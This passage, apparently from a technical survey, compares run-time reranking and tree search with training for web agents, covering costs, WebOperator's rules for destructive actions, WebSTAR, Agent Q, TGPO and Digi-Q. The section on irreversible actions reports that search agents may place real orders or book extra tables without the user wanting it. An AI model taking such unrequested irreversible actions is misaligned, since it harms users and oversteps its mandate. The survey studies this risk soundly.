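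A small trained critic is much cheaper. Kim and colleagues estimate that theirs costs roughly a tenth as much as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. They assume an A100 GPU at $1.19 an hour and an average of 81,287 input tokens (words or parts of words) and 1,953 output tokens per instance. An instance seems to be one page with five candidate actions, or about 16,000 input tokens per action. The prices are from 2025.

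A typical *OpenWebRL* training run made 43,200 calls to its GPT-4.1 judge for about $545 at the prices of the time, or 1.3 cents per call. The main run took about 300 hours on B200 GPUs and 54,000 episodes on live websites. In a shorter run, keeping two screenshots in the agent's context instead of one raised GPU time from about 240 hours to 400, with no consistent gain.

That judge is called once per episode, but a step critic must score every action. With ten steps per episode, this would take 432,000 calls, or about $5,500 at the judge's price per call. A small critic at Kim and colleagues' rates could score the same actions for little more than $100.

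### When training pays for itself

Training becomes cheaper than searching once the agent has served more than N* tasks:

N* = F / ( T · [(n − 1)·c_p + n·c_c + v] )

F is the cost of training, T is the number of steps per task, and n is the number of candidates per step. Each proposal costs c_p and each critic call costs c_c. Extra page loads cost v per step, and v is zero for reranking.

Suppose a B200 costs $5 an hour. A run like *OpenWebRL*'s then costs $2,045, of which $1,500 is for the GPUs and $545 for the judge. Suppose also that the agent takes ten steps per task and chooses among five candidates, and that input tokens cost $0.15 per million and output tokens $0.60, about what GPT-4o-mini cost in 2025. A proposal then costs about $0.0025. Judging all five candidates costs $0.0134 with GPT-4o-mini and a tenth of that with the small critic.

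| Method at run time | Extra cost per task | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking with a small trained critic | $0.11 | 18,000 |
| Reranking with GPT-4o-mini as critic | $0.23 | 8,800 |
| Tree search with GPT-4o | $17 | 120 |

(The last row divides the $14,000 estimate by 812. It includes some calls that an agent without search would also make, so the true break-even point is slightly later.)

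A critic that is ten times cheaper only halves the cost of reranking, to $0.11 per task, because the four extra proposals still cost $0.10. With that critic, sampling 20 proposals per step and judging only five of them would cost nearly $0.50 per task.

The formula assumes that both uses add the same number of successes. If training adds twice as many, the two uses reach the same cost per extra success at half as many tasks. But few teams get a good agent from their first training run. If it takes ten runs, the first break-even point moves from 18,000 tasks to 180,000, and the developer has to pay some of the training cost again whenever it switches to a new base model. The formula also leaves out browser hosting and salaries.

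Some improvements require less computation than using a critic either at run time or in training. In the experiments on 155 tasks described earlier, the full *WebOperator* search generated 31.3 actions per task, compared with 9.3 for the basic agent. Filtering out impossible and broken actions brought nearly half of the improvement and reduced the number of generated actions to 8.7 per task.

### Actions that nobody can undo

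Tree search tries actions to find out where they lead, which is a more serious problem than the computation it uses. A researcher can reset the database after searching on a copy of a shop, but trying "Place order" on a real one buys the camera, and sending a message or deleting a file is just as final.

Going back can also fail after harmless actions. If the agent sets a price filter, opens a camera's product page and presses the back button, the filter may be gone. If it puts a camera in the basket and returns to the results, the page looks the same, but the camera is still in the basket. The usual remedy is to reset the site and replay every action from the start. This is slow, and it is impossible once an action has changed something permanently.

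*WebOperator* separates temporary state, such as scroll position and open tabs, from persistent state, such as server data and cookies. An action that changes persistent state counts as destructive, and the program handles it in three stages:

1. **Before execution**, simple rules flag suspicious actions. Clicking a link or scrolling is safe. Clicking a button is suspicious unless its label is something like "back", "search" or "refresh", and so is pressing Enter in a form.
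2. **When choosing an action**, the search generally tries safe ones first. If its list of untried actions gets too long, it keeps only the highest-scoring destructive one.
3. **After execution**, the program checks what the browser sent to the server. A request that only fetches data confirms that the action was safe. One that submits, changes or deletes data counts as destructive, so the program discards all earlier pages and restarts the search from the current one.

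To return to an earlier page, the program jumps to the nearest address whose page stays the same after a refresh, then repeats the few remaining steps in a separate tab. Before each step, it checks that the button or field it will use and the surrounding elements still match its record. If they don't, it closes the tab and tries something else.

Only about 37% of the actions flagged in the first stage turned out to be destructive. False alarms only delay useful clicks, but missed destructive actions are more dangerous, and the 37% figure doesn't measure how many there were. The rules can miss orders at the many shops that accept guests, because they treat every action as safe when the user isn't signed in. The check in the third stage can detect such a mistake but can't reverse it. The separate tab doesn't help much, since it shares the user's account with the main tab.

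These rules mainly keep the search from relying on pages that no longer exist. They don't check whether the user wants the purchase, and the agent will still make it if the search runs out of safe options. A developer could use the same rules to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but at 37% precision, nearly two out of three requests would be unnecessary. On sites that change constantly, attempts to return to an earlier page may always fail, and the search then becomes an ordinary run without backtracking.

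Reranking actions before execution avoids the extra visits, but the critic must then judge each action without its result, and a bad choice can still make the agent place an order.

Training on live websites has the same problem on a larger scale. In *OpenWebRL*, an agent still in training browsed real sites 54,000 times. Even PRO-CUA, which never executes the candidates it scores, has to let its agent browse to collect pages. This is one reason to train on recorded behaviour instead.

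### Filtering the steps of a stronger agent

Several methods fall between the two uses. They apply a critic or a search to recorded actions, then train the policy on the actions rated best.

The simplest way to train on the results of search is to filter steps. For *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's computer-use agent attempt 1,326 web tasks 16 times each. GPT-4o picked out 13,338 successful runs, and o4-mini scored every step in them from 0 to 10. The team then trained a smaller model to imitate only the steps that scored above 5. The other steps stayed in the history the model reads, so it could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

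Fewer than half of the steps passed, even though every run had succeeded. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on only the steps that passed still worked better than training it on all of them. It completed 43.4% of WebVoyager tasks, averaged over four runs, compared with 32.6%. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±4 points. The paper's headline figure of 47.0% appears to come from a single run. On Mind2Web-Live and Online-Mind2Web, the gains were 2.4 and 4.7 points, within the margin of error.

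The critic agreed with human graders on 73 of 100 steps. The graders approved of 52 of the 100 steps, and of 36 of the 47 that the critic passed, so the filter raised the share of good steps from 52% to 77%. That was enough for a clear gain on WebVoyager, which supports the view that training can tolerate a noisy critic. The critic's scores changed by less than a point on average when the team asked again, which suggests that many of its mistakes were consistent rather than random.

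The method tolerates these mistakes partly because the student cannot exploit them. The critic can only approve actions that the teacher took in a successful run, and it never scores the student's own proposals. The method resembles reranking in this way, except that the candidates come from a stronger model. The student can therefore learn actions it would never have proposed, but it is unlikely to surpass its teacher. The teacher completed 69.2% of the WebVoyager tasks, and the student was still far behind.

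Training the smaller student took about 256 GPU hours, and training the 32-billion-parameter student took 1,024. To make scoring cheaper, He and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on o4-mini's scores. They describe this critic as on par with o4-mini, and it was when they used it to filter the larger student's training data. With the smaller student, it led to worse results than o4-mini on all three benchmarks. On WebVoyager, for example, the student completed 35.4% of tasks instead of 38.4%.

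### Learning preferences from a search tree

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, let the policy search during training and learn from the branches. At each page, the policy proposes several actions and a copy of the original model ranks them. The search tries promising actions, with a bonus for ones it has rarely explored, and continues each attempt to the end. Every action then gets a value

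Q = α · Q_outcome + (1 − α) · Q_rank

where Q_outcome is the average success of the attempts that passed through it, Q_rank reflects the model's ranking, and α sets the balance. When two actions on the same page differ enough in value, they become a training pair for DPO.

DPO implicitly penalizes moving away from a reference policy. With ideal data, the resulting policy has the same form as the best policy for a fixed KL budget, with Q as the score and β controlling how far the policy moves. But each new round uses the latest policy as its reference, so the total distance can keep growing.

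The team tested this on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site, with GPT-4V judging success. Llama-3-70B completed 18.6% of bookings before training and 67.2% after imitating 600 successful runs. DPO on whole episodes raised that to 71.8%. Training on pairs from the search tree gave 75.2% when the values came from outcomes alone, and 81.7% when they also included the model's rankings. The step critic therefore added 6.5 points, compared with 48.6 from imitation. On WebShop, where tasks are about half as long, the full method beat DPO on whole episodes by only 0.9 points.

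*TGPO* builds its tree without live search. It takes several recorded attempts at the same task and merges matching pages, such as those with the same address and screenshot. Where two attempts took different actions from the same page, the method can compare those actions.

Merging also shows how misleading outcome labels can be. The same click, such as sorting by price, might appear in one run that succeeded and in another that failed later for a different reason, so it counts as both good and bad. Such conflicts affected 38.7% of the data for Online-Mind2Web.

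The step reward combines checks on the action with a measure of efficiency, which is the length of the shortest path to the goal divided by the sum of the steps taken so far and the fewest still needed. If the shortest path to the camera takes eight steps, and the agent has taken five and needs at least five more, the efficiency is 8/10, or 0.8. The reward drops by a full point if the agent goes round in a loop. Training then uses a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in reward. The reference policy again limits how much training changes the policy, and the policy can only learn from actions in the recordings.

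On Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, a 14-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 26.8% to 31.8% with imitation, 34.0% with ordinary DPO and 38.4% with *TGPO*. TGPO's gain over DPO is about 13 tasks, or a little over one standard error. KTO, which learns from individual good and bad examples, gives a better test of the tree itself. Its success rate was 27.1% with labels from outcomes and 34.4% with labels from the tree, a difference of almost two standard errors. On 50 tasks from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, a larger agent rose from 36.7% to 70.3% with imitation alone and to 78.6% with TGPO. The recordings appear to come from the same task sets as the tests, so some of these gains may reflect familiarity with the tasks.

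### Imitating the best of several proposals

*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which works with Android phones, comes closest to turning reranking directly into training. Its critic learns from recorded episodes to estimate Q(s, a), the expected future reward of an action. On each recorded screen, the current policy proposes several actions, the critic scores them without anyone having to execute them, and the policy learns to imitate the one with the highest score.

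The critic learns by making its estimates consistent from one step to the next. It adjusts Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward, γ the discount and V(s′) the estimated value of the next screen. The team first had to train the underlying vision model to recognise the effects of actions, because an off-the-shelf model often failed to predict whether a click would open a new page. A critic built on such a model might ignore the action and score only the screen.

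The agent's success rate was 21.2% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best earlier method that learned from recordings. A gain of that size would raise a 50% success rate to about 61%.

If the policy imitated the critic's top choice perfectly, one round of training with five candidates would move it exactly as far as reranking five, at most 0.81 nats per page. The next round's candidates would come from the improved policy, so choosing the best of five again would be equivalent to choosing the best of 25 from the original. After ten rounds with an unchanged critic, it would be equivalent to choosing the best of nearly ten million, and the policy could move up to about 15 nats per page. Repeated imitation can put far more pressure on a critic than reranking does, although real imitation is imperfect.

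### Whether search still helps after training

The same reasoning suggests that reranking should help less after training with the same critic. On average, a random proposal beats half of the original policy's proposals in the critic's ranking, the best of five beats 83%, and the best of 25 beats 96%. Going from a random proposal to the best of five therefore gains 33 percentage points, while going from the best of five to the best of 25 gains only 13.

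Putta and colleagues tested tree search both before and after preference training. (For WebShop, they give two different figures for the baseline of the trained agent.)

| Agent | OpenTable | WebShop (1,087 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 67.2% | 28.6% |
| Before, with search | 84.3% | 48.4% |
| After preference training | 81.7% | 38.4% or 41.5% |
| After, with search | 95.4% | 50.5% |

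Search still helped after training, adding 13.7 points on OpenTable and 9 to 12 on WebShop. These gains were smaller than before training, as expected. On OpenTable, though, search removed about half of the failures before training and three quarters of those that remained afterwards, so training and search worked well together. On WebShop, training added only 2.1 points for an agent that could already search, about one standard error.

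This is weaker evidence for reranking than it looks. The search Putta and colleagues describe runs each attempt to the end and checks whether it succeeded. If the agent also had this success signal during the test, it was partly choosing among attempts whose results it already knew. It may also have booked several tables when the task called for one. Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes during search may be hard to reverse in email, payments and official filings, and they suggest extra safety critics and human oversight.

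Neither *WebSTAR* nor *TGPO* tested reranking after training, but results from repeated attempts give an idea of how much it could help. The 7-billion-parameter *WebSTAR* agent completed 43.3% of WebVoyager tasks in one attempt and 64.2% in at least one of four. With four attempts per task, *OpenWebRL*'s agent exceeded 90% on each of its three benchmarks. A perfect judge choosing among finished attempts could match these figures, but scoring errors inflate them. If the evaluator wrongly passed 10% of failures at random, an agent that always failed would appear to succeed on 34% of tasks with four attempts at each.

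In *WebSTAR*, when the 7-billion-parameter model learned to write a short thought before each action, its single-attempt score on WebVoyager barely changed (44.8% without thoughts, 43.3% with them), but its score over four attempts rose from 57.2% to 64.2%. This looks more like greater variety than the more stable behaviour that He and colleagues infer, since four attempts can only solve more tasks at the same single-attempt rate if their failures overlap less. That variety would give a critic more to choose from when reranking after training.
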